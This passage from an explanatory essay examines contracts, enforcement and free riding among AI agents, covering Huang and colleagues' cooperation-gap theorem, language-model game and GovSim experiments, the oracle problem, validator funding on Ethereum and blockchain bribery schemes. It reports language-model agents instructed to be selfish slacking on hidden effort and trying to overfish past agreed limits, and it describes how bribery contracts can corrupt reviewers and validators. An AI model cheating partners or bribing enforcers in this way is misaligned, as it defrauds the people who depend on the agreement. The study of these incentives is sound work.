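| Works hard | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Slacks | 20 | 14 | −4 |
| Contributes nothing | 24 | 24 | 6 |

Without a contract, each agent always earns the most by contributing nothing, so both end with 6 coins. A fine of 10 coins for contributing nothing is enough to prevent this. But an agent whose partner works hard still earns 20 by slacking and only 18 by working hard, so the best outcome, where both work hard and earn 18, isn't an equilibrium.

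With these payoffs, what remains is milder than the prisoner's dilemma to which Huang and colleagues compare it, because an agent whose partner slacks does better to work hard. In the best equilibrium, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 35 coins instead of 36. If the agents can't settle who slacks, each may choose at random. In that equilibrium, each works hard a third of the time and averages 16 coins, for a total of 32.

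### The cooperation gap

In the general theory, a contract divides all possible situations into groups, called cells, and must apply the same rules to every situation in a cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation it contains. Suppose some parts of the project are safety-critical and need weeks of testing, while others are prototypes that both firms want quickly. If the contract's terms can't separate the two kinds, they fall in the same cell, and any rule about testing will be wrong for one kind.

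Hidden effort is a slightly different problem. Hard work is best in every situation in the example above, but the contract can't distinguish it from low effort. Huang and colleagues treat the failure to distinguish actions and the failure to distinguish situations as limits on what a contract can refer to.

They measure the resulting loss as the cooperation gap:

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W_SI(M, ω)]

Here M is the contract or other mechanism, and ω is the situation. W\* is the highest total payoff the agents could reach in that situation, and W_SI is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in an equilibrium under M. E is the average over situations, weighted by probability. The software project has only one situation, so the gap is 36 − 35, or 1 coin.

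The irreducible-gap theorem states that the gap is greater than zero for every mechanism that satisfies a condition called strict incontractibility. This is compatible with the theorem of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell that contracts always achieve the highest possible total, because their theorem assumes that contracts can cover every relevant event. The only dispute is over which assumptions describe real deals.

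Prosocial agents can close the gap because they maximise their own payoff plus λ times the group's total, where λ measures how much they care about the group. In the software project, an agent with a hard-working partner values working hard at 18 + 36λ and slacking at 20 + 35λ, so it works hard once λ reaches 2. Two such agents wouldn't need the fine, since contributing nothing would be worth only 24 + 24λ. Huang and colleagues also prove that making all agents equally prosocial never destroys an existing efficient equilibrium.

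### What the proof assumes

Strict incontractibility means that, with positive probability, a situation arises in which no efficient combination of actions is an equilibrium under the contract. The theorem follows almost immediately, because self-interested agents who fall short of the best total in those situations and can't exceed it in any other must average less than the best.

So the proof assumes most of what it sets out to show, and the argument depends on how often the assumption holds. An incontractible cell isn't enough, because a game can have several equilibria, and a different one might be best in each situation. The theorem also doesn't show that the gap is large. The minimum gap it guarantees is the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest loss from a less than ideal outcome. If those are 1 in 1,000 and 1 coin, the guaranteed gap is a thousandth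 of a coin.

Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they argue that such cases are unrealistic. Some facts can't be proved to an enforcer, some situations are too complicated to describe, and unlikely events may not be worth drafting a clause for. Parties also sometimes leave terms vague on purpose. These are good reasons to expect incomplete contracts, but they don't show that incompleteness usually eliminates every efficient equilibrium.

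Huang and colleagues do prove that two more specific conditions are sufficient. One is that an agent can cheat without changing anything the contract can check. The contract must then treat the cheat and the honest agent alike, so cheating keeps its advantage. This condition is hard to meet because poor work often leaves traces. If slacking reliably reduced the project's revenue and the contract could check the revenue, it could fine both agents 3 coins whenever revenue fell short. An agent would then earn 17 coins by slacking, compared with 18 by working. But if revenue also varied by chance, the contract would sometimes fine agents that had worked hard.

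The other condition is that the gain from cheating exceeds the largest penalty available. This is probably the more common problem for programmable enforcement. The translator, for example, could sell the client's secrets for far more than its deposit.

An older objection to the whole approach comes from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties don't need to describe future situations if they can forecast the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. They can write the contract in terms of payoffs instead. Huang and colleagues answer that other economists have disputed these conditions, particularly the commitment not to renegotiate. But smart contracts are good at that kind of commitment, so this answer is weaker for AI agents than for people. Maskin and Tirole's approach seems less useful against hidden effort, because an agent that can't see its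 partner slacking has nothing to report.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims in its May 2026 preprint that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss. The abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML has the more cautious phrase "no common mechanism" instead.

### Testing language models with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five language models in 27,000 one-off games, each between two copies of the same model. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas and others were stag hunts, in which cooperating gives the highest payoff if the partner also cooperates but leaves a player worse off than not cooperating if the partner doesn't. In one version of each game, the players also chose between high and low effort, which no contract could cover.

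The players had up to five turns to negotiate an agreement. In some games the agreement remained an unenforced promise. In others, another model turned it into code that could fine players, transfer payoffs between them or override their choices, but not their effort. Some players had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some had instructions to maximise the group's total, and some had neither instruction.

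The table gives the percentage of hidden-effort games that ended in the best possible joint outcome. The three figures in each cell are for selfish, uninstructed and prosocial players, in that order.

| | Agreement enforced by code | Unenforced agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 / 86 / 100 | 0 / 93 / 100 | 0 / 44 / 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 / 88 / 99 | 0 / 93 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
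| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38 / 87 / 100 | 52 / 98 / 100 | 0 / 2 / 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61 / 96 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 / 80 / 100 | 0 / 59 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, average | 39 / 87 / 100 | 10 / 89 / 100 | 0 / 9 / 99 |
| Stag hunt, average | 32 / 82 / 98 | 17 / 94 / 99 | 15 / 28 / 100 |

Huang and colleagues found that under enforced contracts, the gap was about 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. Without the hidden choice of effort, the gap was 16 points in both games, small enough to be due to chance. Contracts worked much better when they could cover everything that mattered, which fits the theory.

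But the measure exaggerates the loss. It counts any outcome short of the best as a complete failure, so a total of 35 coins out of 36 would score the same as 12. In actual payoffs, selfish players with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial players without contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt. Players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated only 82% of the time, so some of the shortfall there came from open defection, which a contract could have prevented.

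The near-perfect scores of prosocial players are also unsurprising. These models could see all the payoffs and had been told to maximise the total, so the games mostly tested whether they could follow that instruction.

The uninstructed players are harder to fit into the theory. They reached the best outcome in an average of 82% to 94% of games with an agreement, and did slightly better when nobody enforced it. Much of the gap therefore depends on telling the models to be selfish. However, a sample prompt in the paper tells players to honour their commitment, which may explain part of this result. Without an agreement, most uninstructed models rarely reached the best outcome. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from simpler games with no contracts or instructions, and found it was about 4.1 for GPT-4o and close to zero for the other four models.

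### Sharing a lake

The other experiment used GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 months. The fish left in the lake each month double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully every time, and the group catches 600 tons in a year. If the stock falls too low, it collapses.

Across 900 runs, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake alive about four months longer. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced agreements reduced it by about 28 tons when the growth rate was fixed and had no clear effect when the growth rate varied at random.

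The enforced contracts did badly because agents set the limits too low. One group using GPT-4o allowed each agent only 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. Among selfish agents, the fish stock lasted 8.3 months with enforced contracts instead of 6.2, but the agents caught 65% of what the lake could sustain instead of 84%. The groups could vote on new terms every month, yet they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which their contract was wasteful.

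These losses came from poor drafting and don't support the theorem, because agents can write the best contract when the growth rate is fixed and known. Enforcement also didn't stop selfish agents from trying to break the rules. They tried to take more than the limit in 28% of rounds under enforced contracts, where the code cut their catch back to the limit, and in 39% of rounds under unenforced ones.

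### The oracle problem

In the software project, the contract has no source of information about effort. Blockchain developers face the same limit in practice whenever a contract depends on facts outside its ledger, and they call it the oracle problem. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, gives the example of a contract that moves money between two developers depending on the temperature in a city. The contract pays according to the reported temperature, even if the report is wrong.

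A false report can be hard to undo. Duley and colleagues imagine a contract that pays out every day for a year, based on the temperature on one date. Even if someone immediately discovers that the reading was wrong, the contract keeps paying because nobody can correct the record.

Delivering data to a contract more securely doesn't solve the problem. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, points out that a cryptographic proof can show that nobody altered the data on the way, but not that they were true in the first place. Averaging prices over time protects a contract from a sudden false price, but a sudden change may also be real. Several oracles can check one another, but not if somebody controls most of them. A digital signature can prove that a university issued a certificate, but readers still have to trust the university.

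Caldarelli expects AI to help by spotting anomalies, extracting facts from text and rating sources, but not to remove the dependence on reports that nobody can verify. In the hotel deal, a language model acting as evaluator could read all 200 descriptions and judge the Portuguese, so the contract could cover quality as well as punctuality. However, the translation contains no evidence of whether the translator sold next season's prices to a rival.

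### When the terms stop making sense

An agent may also know that the situation has changed but be unable to act on it. In *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, Vatiero argues that fixed code prevents useful changes to an agreement as well as opportunistic ones. He describes a rental car that won't start unless the renter has paid. The owner has an accident and needs to get to hospital. The renter wants to drive them there but doesn't have enough money in the digital wallet. Both want to set the contract aside, but they would have to spend time renegotiating it or writing a new one.

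Vatiero also considers a sudden rise in costs. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 100 dollars for a part that is worth 150 to it. The supplier expects to spend 80 dollars making the part, and puts down a deposit of 120. If the cost then jumps to 200 dollars, the part costs 50 dollars more to make than it is worth. But the supplier would lose 100 dollars by delivering and 120 by refusing, so it delivers. Larger deposits deter cheating more reliably, but they also force agents to keep promises whose total cost has come to exceed their benefit.

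A deposit of 50 dollars, payable to the buyer, would work better here. It covers the profit the buyer would lose, so the supplier would deliver whenever the part cost less than 150 dollars and refuse when it cost more. But the parties need to know what the part is worth to the buyer to set the deposit at this level, and the buyer may have reason to exaggerate that value.

Parties could try to write a clause for every such event, but Vatiero argues that this costs more than it is worth when the events are unlikely. With a traditional contract, the parties can leave gaps for a court to fill. He concedes that courts are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, so smart contracts may still be cheaper where the legal system works badly.

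Drafting contracts can discourage agents from trading. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 language-model agents and gave them the option of signing contracts with a fixed penalty. The agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk to each other, though Ng and Shen ran each version only once. A contract's structure can also be too rigid for some deals. In the discussion of the escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues, one participant objected that its single cycle of payment, delivery and evaluation doesn't suit investment strategies, and suggested jobs with two linked phases.

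One remedy is to let the parties change the code if they all agree. AI agents could do this in seconds, which would solve the problem of the trip to the hospital. But if the buyer insisted on the original price, it wouldn't help the supplier whose costs had risen. It would also weaken deterrence. Suppose a translator misses its deadline and the contract is about to destroy its 40-dollar deposit. The translator can offer the client 10 dollars to cancel the penalty, which leaves both better off. An agent that expects to pay 10 dollars instead of losing 40 has less reason to meet the deadline.

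### Showing that an agent is prosocial

Prosocial agents could handle unforeseen events without detailed terms, but selfish agents can exploit them. In the software project without a contract, an agent that cares only about the total keeps working hard even if its partner contributes nothing, because its work raises the total from 12 coins to 24. The partner gets all 24. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a group to collapse.

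A contract that rules out contributing nothing limits the damage, because a hard-working agent with a slacking partner then earns 15 coins instead of 0. Suppose that agents in a large market either always work hard or always slack, meet at random, and become more common if their type earns more. With the contract, hard workers settle at a third of the market, and everyone averages 16 coins. Without it, selfish agents can contribute nothing and always earn more than the hard workers, which eventually disappear. Prosocial agents may therefore need contracts to survive, and even then selfish agents prevent them from reaching 18 coins each.

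To reach 18, they would have to recognise one another and refuse other partners. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents check each other's source code for prosociality before working together. This again requires commitment, which contracts were supposed to provide. In the experiments, prosociality was only an instruction in the prompt. Secure hardware might prove that the instruction was there, but not that the model would follow it when a large sum was at stake.

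Someone also has to choose to deploy such agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* observes that prosocial prompts and training can help only when model providers and users adopt them. A firm whose partner uses a hard-working agent earns 18 coins if it also uses one and 20 if it uses an agent that slacks.

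## Who pays for enforcement and who joins

Firms face a similar temptation to let others pay for the enforcer. Evaluators, checkers and blockchain operators need an income, and the deterrent they provide protects every agent in the market, including those that haven't paid. If funding is voluntary, free riding on fees could replace free riding on punishment.

Models often exclude this problem by assumption. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), for example, an outside institution supplies all the rewards and fines, so second-order free riding can't arise. Some simulations with language models use mediators that charge no fee.

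### A fee in the five-agent game

If a contract has a voluntary fee of 1 coin a round for each of the five agents, an agent that skips the fee ends the round 1 coin ahead of those that pay. The levy for pool punishment has the same weakness.

Fining non-payers changes this. Suppose the enforcer spends the fees on fining agents that haven't paid, and each coin it spends destroys three of theirs. If two of the other four agents pay, an agent that doesn't pay splits a 6-coin fine with two others, so it loses 2 coins to save 1. If only one other agent pays, four non-payers split a 3-coin fine, and each loses only 0.75 coins. An agent should pay if at least two others do, and otherwise keep its coin. This is a coordination game in which everybody paying and nobody paying are both equilibria.

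A simpler option is for a smart contract to collect the fee when an agent joins and deny service to any agent that hasn't paid. But the contract can't take money from an agent that never joined, so the problem becomes whether agents join.

Whether agents join depends on what outsiders get. If the contract can exclude outsiders from the common pot, an outsider has 10 coins and a member has 29, so everybody joins. But some benefits reach everyone, as when fishing limits protect a shared lake. If the pot pays outsiders too, staying out becomes another way to free-ride.

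One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough agents join and otherwise returns their money. The table shows what each agent ends with if exactly the required number join. Outsiders neither contribute nor pay the fee.

| Members required | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 17 | 28 |
| 4 | 23 | 34 |
| 5 | 29 | – |

No member gains by leaving, because the contract would lapse and everyone would fall back to 10 coins. An outsider wouldn't gain by joining either, since it would give up 4 coins by contributing and 1 more in fees. A higher threshold is better for the group but easier to block. If the contract requires all five agents, a single one that is offline or badly programmed leaves everyone with 10 coins. With a lower threshold, each agent would rather be an outsider, so they may all wait for others to join first.

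### Paying for a police force in the laboratory

Traulsen and colleagues studied both who pays for enforcement and who joins, using 100 volunteers in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and receive a fixed €0.40, or join a public goods game and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among those who joined.

Depending on the group, players could use peer punishment, pool punishment, or both. For pool punishment, players decided whether to pay a €0.50 tax to a "police" before they saw who had contributed. Each tax payment added €1 to the fine for every free rider. After ten rounds of the main game, players who contributed but didn't pay for punishment faced the same fines as free riders for the remaining 15 rounds.

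When the police was the only option, few players paid the tax until non-payers faced fines. Once they did, a majority of the group paid it in 83% of the last ten rounds, but with only six groups, this wasn't significantly different from half. In the eight groups that also had peer punishment as an option, a majority chose the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared.

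However, in the groups with no other option, fining people who didn't pay for the police reduced average earnings by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round. That was only 11 cents more than a player could get by staying out, and less than half the €1.05 each would have earned if everybody had contributed and nobody had paid for punishment. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that the players would have been better off going back to peer punishment. But no player could gain by switching alone, because one who stopped paying while the other four continued would save €0.50 and face a €4 fine.

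Much of this waste came from the experiment's design. The tax was as large as the contribution, to match an earlier mathematical model, and the fines were far larger than necessary. A contract that charges a few cents to protect a 100-dollar deal wouldn't waste a third of the gains. But the experiment shows that fining non-payers can keep a group paying for more enforcement than it needs.

An enforcer with limited funds also has to choose whom to fine first. In their 2017 experiment, Ozono and colleagues gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens for the common pot and 9 for a punishment fund in every round. When each token in the fund paid for one token of fines, groups reached high cooperation only if fines went first to members who held back tokens from the fund, and then to those who held back tokens from the pot. With the opposite order, the fund collected too little to deter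 anybody. Fining only those who held back from the fund brought in plenty of money but did little to raise contributions to the pot.

When each token paid for three tokens of fines, the order stopped mattering, and even the groups that fined free riders first all contributed fully from the fourth round on. Slashing resembles this case because confiscating a deposit costs the contract very little. The contract's own records also show who has paid the fee, so its money can go toward finding offences that are harder to detect.

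### An enforcer that keeps what it doesn't spend

The police in these experiments followed fixed rules and had no interests of their own. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) gave the job to a person instead in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*. They divided 270 students into 45 groups of six, each with one leader who could fine the five followers over 15 rounds. In 27 groups, each follower could give the leader 20 tokens a round. In the other 18, the experimenters paid the leader. Leaders kept whatever they didn't spend on fines.

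Followers contributed more than 80% on average in 8 of the 27 groups that funded their own leader, and in none of the other 18 groups. Leaders with a guaranteed income punished less, since imposing fines cost them money and earned them nothing.

Among the leaders who relied on their followers, ten punished both free riders and followers who withheld support. Their groups contributed the most, and their followers earned the most. Seven leaders punished only free riders, received little support and soon lacked the money to punish effectively.

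Five other leaders punished only those who withheld support. Their groups contributed less to the common pot, but these leaders earned about as much as those who punished both kinds of offence. They also earned about 43 tokens a round more than their followers, compared with about 5 more for leaders who punished both. Because the leaders chose whom to punish, the experiment can't establish that their choices caused the differences in contributions.

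A smart contract can't benefit from leftover money, but the people and agents it relies on for judgement can be tempted in this way. An evaluator that gets the same fee however carefully it works is in the same position as the leaders with a guaranteed income.

### Getting agents to join

Fining non-payers can keep an existing fund going, but it doesn't explain how the fund gets started. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) models a very large population in which agents copy strategies that earn more. In this model, a few agents who pay for punishment never spread among free riders, even if the fund also fines non-payers and agents can opt out of the game. The payers always bear the cost, while most free riders never meet them.

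A reward fund can get agents to pay for punishment. In the model, some agents donate to a fund, an outside source adds to the donations, and everyone who contributes to the common pot gets a share of the fund. Agents that also pay for punishment get a larger share. Donors to the reward fund spread first. Then the agents that pay for punishment replace them, because they collect rewards without donating. The reward fund disappears, but by then almost everyone pays for punishment, and the fines on non-payers keep them paying.

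Sasaki and colleagues compare this to subsidies for green cars that expire once enough people have bought one. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly waive its fees for early members. The model still requires an outsider to top up the fund at the start, and that outsider needs a reason to do so.

Agents may also stay out because they expect to lose by joining. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studied a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which players first decide whether to join an agreement to cooperate. The agreement takes effect only if both join, and they then split a fee. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1.

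If the institution only punishes, players who join and cooperate have an evolutionary advantage over those who stay out and defect only when each player's half of the fee is less than 1, the gain from mutual cooperation. Larger fines can't raise this limit, because players who refuse to join never pay them. If the institution instead spends 2 per player on rewarding those who keep the agreement, the limit rises to 3.

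Han found that an institution that relies on fines often does better if it spends part of its budget rewarding players just for joining, especially when the fee is high. If it spends too much on this, the population fills up with players who join, collect the reward and then cheat. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) likewise finds that coordination peaks when enough of the budget goes to encouraging participation.

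These results depend on where the money comes from. In Han's model, the institution is simply given a budget, and a reward of 1 costs it as much as a fine of 1. With programmable enforcement, fines cost less because the contract already holds the deposit that it confiscates, so the institution can spend more of its money on attracting members. But rewards are a continuing expense when agents behave well, whereas fines are needed only when they don't.

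The effect of fines also depends on the threshold, the minimum number of members an agreement needs to take effect. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) simulated 10,000 agents on a grid that played in groups of five with their neighbours. When an agreement needed only a few members, free riders stayed out, so the fines seldom reached them. Strong fines worked best when the agreement required four or five members. With weak fines, cooperation survived under harsher conditions if the threshold was intermediate. When the institution instead rewarded members that kept the agreement, cooperation was common at every threshold.

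### Where the money comes from

Ethereum pays its enforcers, the validators, mostly by creating new currency. In *EIP-8363*, a draft proposal to change validators' pay, pintail, de Tychey and colleagues (2026) calculate that the network issues about 1,054,000 new ether a year to validators, who had about 40 million ether on deposit at the time. Over the year to July 2026, validators received less than 78,300 ether from the fees users add to get priority and from controlling the order of transactions (MEV).

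By the end of September, validators had 43.8 million ether on deposit, 35.9% of the total supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). They were earning 2.63% a year, and only 0.10 percentage points of that came from priority fees and MEV.

New issuance costs everyone who holds ether, because it makes existing coins a smaller share of the total. At the rate that pintail and colleagues give, someone with 100 ether who stakes none of it loses the equivalent of about 0.9 ether a year. No holder can refuse to pay, but most of the money goes to other holders, since anyone can stake. Blockworks' *ethereum financials* treats issuance as largely a transfer from those who don't stake to those who do, and counts only the part that goes to staking operators as a cost to holders as a whole.

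This arrangement charges people for holding ether, but an agent can use the network while holding very little. The agents in the hotel deal pay each other in digital dollars and need ether only for transaction fees, so they pay almost nothing toward issuance. People who hold ether as savings pay for most of the enforcement these agents rely on.

The fees are hard to avoid, because validators won't process a transaction without one. The average fee for four common types of transaction was 45 cents in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If the hotel deal needed four transactions at that price, the two agents would pay less than 2 dollars in total. But Ethereum destroys the base fee that every user must pay, as Blockworks' *Ethereum hits longest inflationary period since Merge* explains, so validators keep only the extra that users offer for priority. Destroying the base fee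 reduces the supply of ether, which offsets part of every holder's loss from issuance.

Confiscated deposits bring in less money as enforcement improves, although they look like the fairest source of funding because only cheats pay. In the earlier example of the verifier's dilemma, rewards from confiscated deposits just cover the cost of checking, and only because 1% of claims are false. If cheating stopped, this income would stop too, and honest agents would have to pay for any further checks.

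An enforcer could also charge a filing fee to whoever brings a complaint, but this fee falls mainly on victims and discourages small claims. Suppose a poor translation costs the client 20 dollars and the filing fee is 30. The client won't complain, so the translator can do poor work without being punished. If the loser has to refund the winner's fee, the client should complain if its chance of winning is above 60%. The refund rule helps more when the evidence is clear than in a dispute about style.

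Enforcers' pay is hard to change once they depend on it. In *EIP-8363*, pintail and colleagues propose destroying a growing share of validators' rewards as more ether is staked, because they believe that deposits beyond a certain level make Ethereum less secure. At the current level of staking, the yield would eventually fall from about 2.6% to 1.2%. Sawinyh (2026), in an article also titled *EIP-8363*, reports that the founders of two of the largest staking businesses campaigned publicly against the proposal.

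Another proposal, *Validator Redirected Revenue* (Lesaege, 2026), deals directly with free riding. Validators would vote on giving up to 10% of their rewards to shared projects such as software and infrastructure, and if a majority agreed, all would have to pay. Each validator could vote for the payment without worrying that others wouldn't pay. But people who hold ether without staking would still benefit without paying, and a majority could send the money to itself. Critics called the idea a tax that would bring politics into the protocol (The Block, *Ethereum 'tax' debate erupts over proposal to redirect portion of staking rewards*, 2026).

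### Who gets to be the enforcer

Ethereum selects its enforcers by deposit. An operator needs at least 32 ether to run a validator (*Market Inefficiency in Cryptoasset Markets*, 2026), and the validator's balance determines its chance of being chosen to propose the next block (*When Staking Rewards Compound*, 2026). An operator can't increase its total chance of selection by splitting its money among fake identities.

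This method favours the wealthy and those who manage other people's money. About 90% of staked ether goes through operators that stake for customers, according to *Validator Redirected Revenue*. Eloranta and Helminen (2025) found in *Impact of Consensus Issuance Yield Curve Changes on Competitive Dynamics* that large pools earned a 12% higher average return than pools with a single validator. pintail and colleagues worry that operators could become too big to fail. If customers expect the community to reverse a huge loss, they stop demanding compensation for the risk, which makes the largest operators even cheaper to use.

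Voting favours candidates who are well known or willing to pay for support. One participant in the discussion of *Validator Redirected Revenue* cites an article by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, on the blockchains EOS and BitShares. When voters fill a fixed number of places, a candidate only has to buy enough votes to get into the winning group, even if it isn't the best.

Choosing reviewers by lottery makes it harder to know in advance whom to influence, and gives small operators a chance of being selected. But if every identity has the same chance, an operator with a thousand fake ones will win most of the draws, so a lottery in an open market usually has to weight entries by deposit. A lottery also doesn't select for skill. If a fifth of the reviewers in a pool are careless, a random panel of three has about a 10% chance of a careless majority.

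In small deals, whoever writes the contract can name the enforcer, as the client names the evaluator in the hotel deal. This makes it easy to find one that reads Portuguese, but an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to please the clients that appoint it. The translator can turn down a job if it doesn't trust the evaluator, but if most clients name the same few evaluators, it may have to accept one of them or go without work.

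## Whether enforcers can be bribed or captured

An evaluator that depends on clients for work may favour them even if nobody asks it to. Someone with enough at stake can also bribe it. In the hotel deal, a translator about to lose its 40-dollar deposit could offer 10 dollars each to two of the three review panel members and still save 20.

Bribery is normally risky for both sides. A reviewer may take a translator's bribe and still vote as it likes, or the translator may refuse to pay after the vote, and neither can go to court. A smart contract removes this risk, as it does in honest trades, by holding the payment in escrow and releasing it on proof of the requested act. The two sides don't have to trust or even know each other.

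Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, credit Joseph Bonneau with the first peer-reviewed description of bribing attacks, published in 2016. Bonneau called his paper *Why buy when you can rent?* because an attacker who needs a majority of a blockchain's computing power only briefly can rent it instead of owning it. In 2018 Patrick McCorry and colleagues built the first practical version, using Ethereum contracts that could pay miners in the attacked system's own currency or in another one.

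### A bribe that costs nothing

A briber may not have to pay the bribe. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's bribery scheme against systems that ask many people to vote on a fact and reward those who vote with the majority. These systems rely on each voter expecting the others to vote truthfully.

Suppose 11 reviewers vote on whether a translation is acceptable, and each earns 10 dollars for voting with the majority. The translation is bad. The translator sets up a contract that promises 11 dollars to every reviewer who votes to accept it, but only if the majority rejects it. (In the name of the attack, P is the 10-dollar reward and epsilon is the extra dollar.) Each reviewer then faces these payoffs:

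| | Votes to reject | Votes to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Most others reject | 10 | 11 |
| Most others accept | 0 | 10 |

Voting to accept pays more whichever way the majority votes, except when the other ten reviewers split evenly and either vote pays 10 dollars. So all 11 reviewers accept the bad translation, and the translator owes them nothing because the majority didn't reject it. The translator only has to show that it could have paid 55 dollars, the most it could owe, since at most five of the 11 can end up in the minority. The scheme works even if every reviewer is sure it will fail, because the translator bears the risk of failure.

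Deposits force the translator to promise more, but it pays no more if the promise works. If reviewers in the minority also lose a 1,000-dollar deposit, the translator has to promise 1,011 dollars per vote and lock up 5,055 dollars, which it still gets back if the promise works. Buterin favours a version in which the minority loses more of its deposits the closer the vote is, and suggests that people may be comfortable assuming that no attacker is rich enough to beat it.

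The reviewers could try to outwit the briber by splitting their votes. If six reject the translation and five accept it, the right side wins and the group earns 115 dollars instead of 110. But each reviewer would rather be one of the five, and if too many act on that, the briber wins and pays nothing. Alternatively, a later vote could decide who voted correctly in an earlier one, so that an attacker has to corrupt every later vote as well. However, if reviewers expect somebody to buy a vote far in the future, they have a reason to go along with the briber in every vote before it.

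Matsushima and Noda's digital court may be open to the same trick. Its selfish members report the truth only because they face a very small fine for disagreeing, so a promised payment slightly larger than the fine could persuade them to lie.

### Paying for the act or for the result

Karakostas and colleagues study bribes to validators for signing two conflicting versions of the ledger. They assume that every validator is self-interested and that a successful attack lowers the price of the blockchain's currency, which validators hold. Under these assumptions, the outcome depends heavily on when the briber pays. The table includes Buterin's case for comparison, though it concerns votes that reward people for siding with the majority.

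| The briber pays | Does accepting pay if the others stay honest? | Does accepting pay if the others accept? |
|---|---|---|
| For the act, whatever the result | Yes | Yes |
| Only if the attack succeeds | No | Yes |
| Only if the attack fails | Yes | Yes, though the briber pays nothing |

If a briber pays validators for signing whether or not the attack succeeds, a small validator should accept even if it expects all the others to refuse. Its one bad signature won't make the attack succeed, so it collects the bribe on top of its normal income and the currency it holds keeps its value. Universal honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, a validator that accepts alone earns nothing extra, so universal honesty is an equilibrium, but universal corruption is too.

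This reasoning implies that small enforcers are cheap to bribe. Newman, in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, points out that a small miner barely affects whether an attack succeeds and loses little if it does. Suppose an attack would destroy $1 billion of miners' holdings. A miner with 30% of the total would lose $300 million and could well decide the outcome. A miner with 0.1% would lose $1 million, and if its help raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, its expected loss from helping is $1,000. An attacker could then bribe 501 out of a thousand such miners for about $500,000. Spreading enforcement among many small operators stops any one of them from taking over, but it may make them easier to bribe.

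Bitcoin miners could also use bribes to attack each other. In *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools*, Sarenche, Nikova and Preneel (2025) model a mining pool that pays other pools to discard a rival's blocks. This wastes the rival's computing power. Bitcoin then adjusts to make blocks easier to produce, so the attacker earns enough extra to cover the bribe. In their model, a pool of any size can profit by doing this to smaller pools, but only if the attack lasts at least two weeks.

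### What a vote on Ethereum costs

Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote three bribery contracts for Ethereum and estimated the cost of using them. The first pays validators to vote against the newest block so that the briber's block replaces it. Whenever the attack could succeed, the bribes totaled less than 0.09 ether (about $334), much less than a block producer can typically earn by controlling the order of transactions in a block.

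The attack works only if the briber is already due to produce the next two blocks and many other validators are willing to take money. By the paper's formula, a briber with almost no stake needs about 53% of the others to accept, a briber with 10% of the stake needs 48%, and one with 30% needs a third. Since the chance of producing a block depends on deposits, an operator with 1% of the stake gets two in a row less than once a day on average, and an operator with 10% gets them about 70 times a day.

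The price is low because the bribe only has to exceed what a validator earns for a single vote. Validators had about 115 billion dollars on deposit at the time, but these deposits don't deter the attack because Ethereum can't slash anyone for it. Validators are slashed for signing two conflicting votes, and a bribed validator signs only one, for the wrong block. The chance of a penalty, p, is therefore zero, so no deposit is large enough to satisfy the rule that it must exceed g/p.

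The second contract pays validators to leave the network, which increases the briber's share of those that remain. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues use the largest staking operator, Lido, as a hypothetical briber. Lido would need about 318,000 validators to leave to raise its share of the stake from 23.9% to 33%, where it could threaten to stop the network from confirming blocks. It would have to pay each one 9.23 ether, or about $41,000 at September 2025 prices, for a total of about 2.9 million ether.

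The extra staking income wouldn't cover this. The briber would need more than 250,000 ether a year from some outside source, perhaps by harming Ethereum or by attracting the withdrawn money to its own business. Validators are free to leave, so there is again nothing to slash. But the contract as written doesn't prevent a validator from taking the bribe, leaving and coming back under a new identity.

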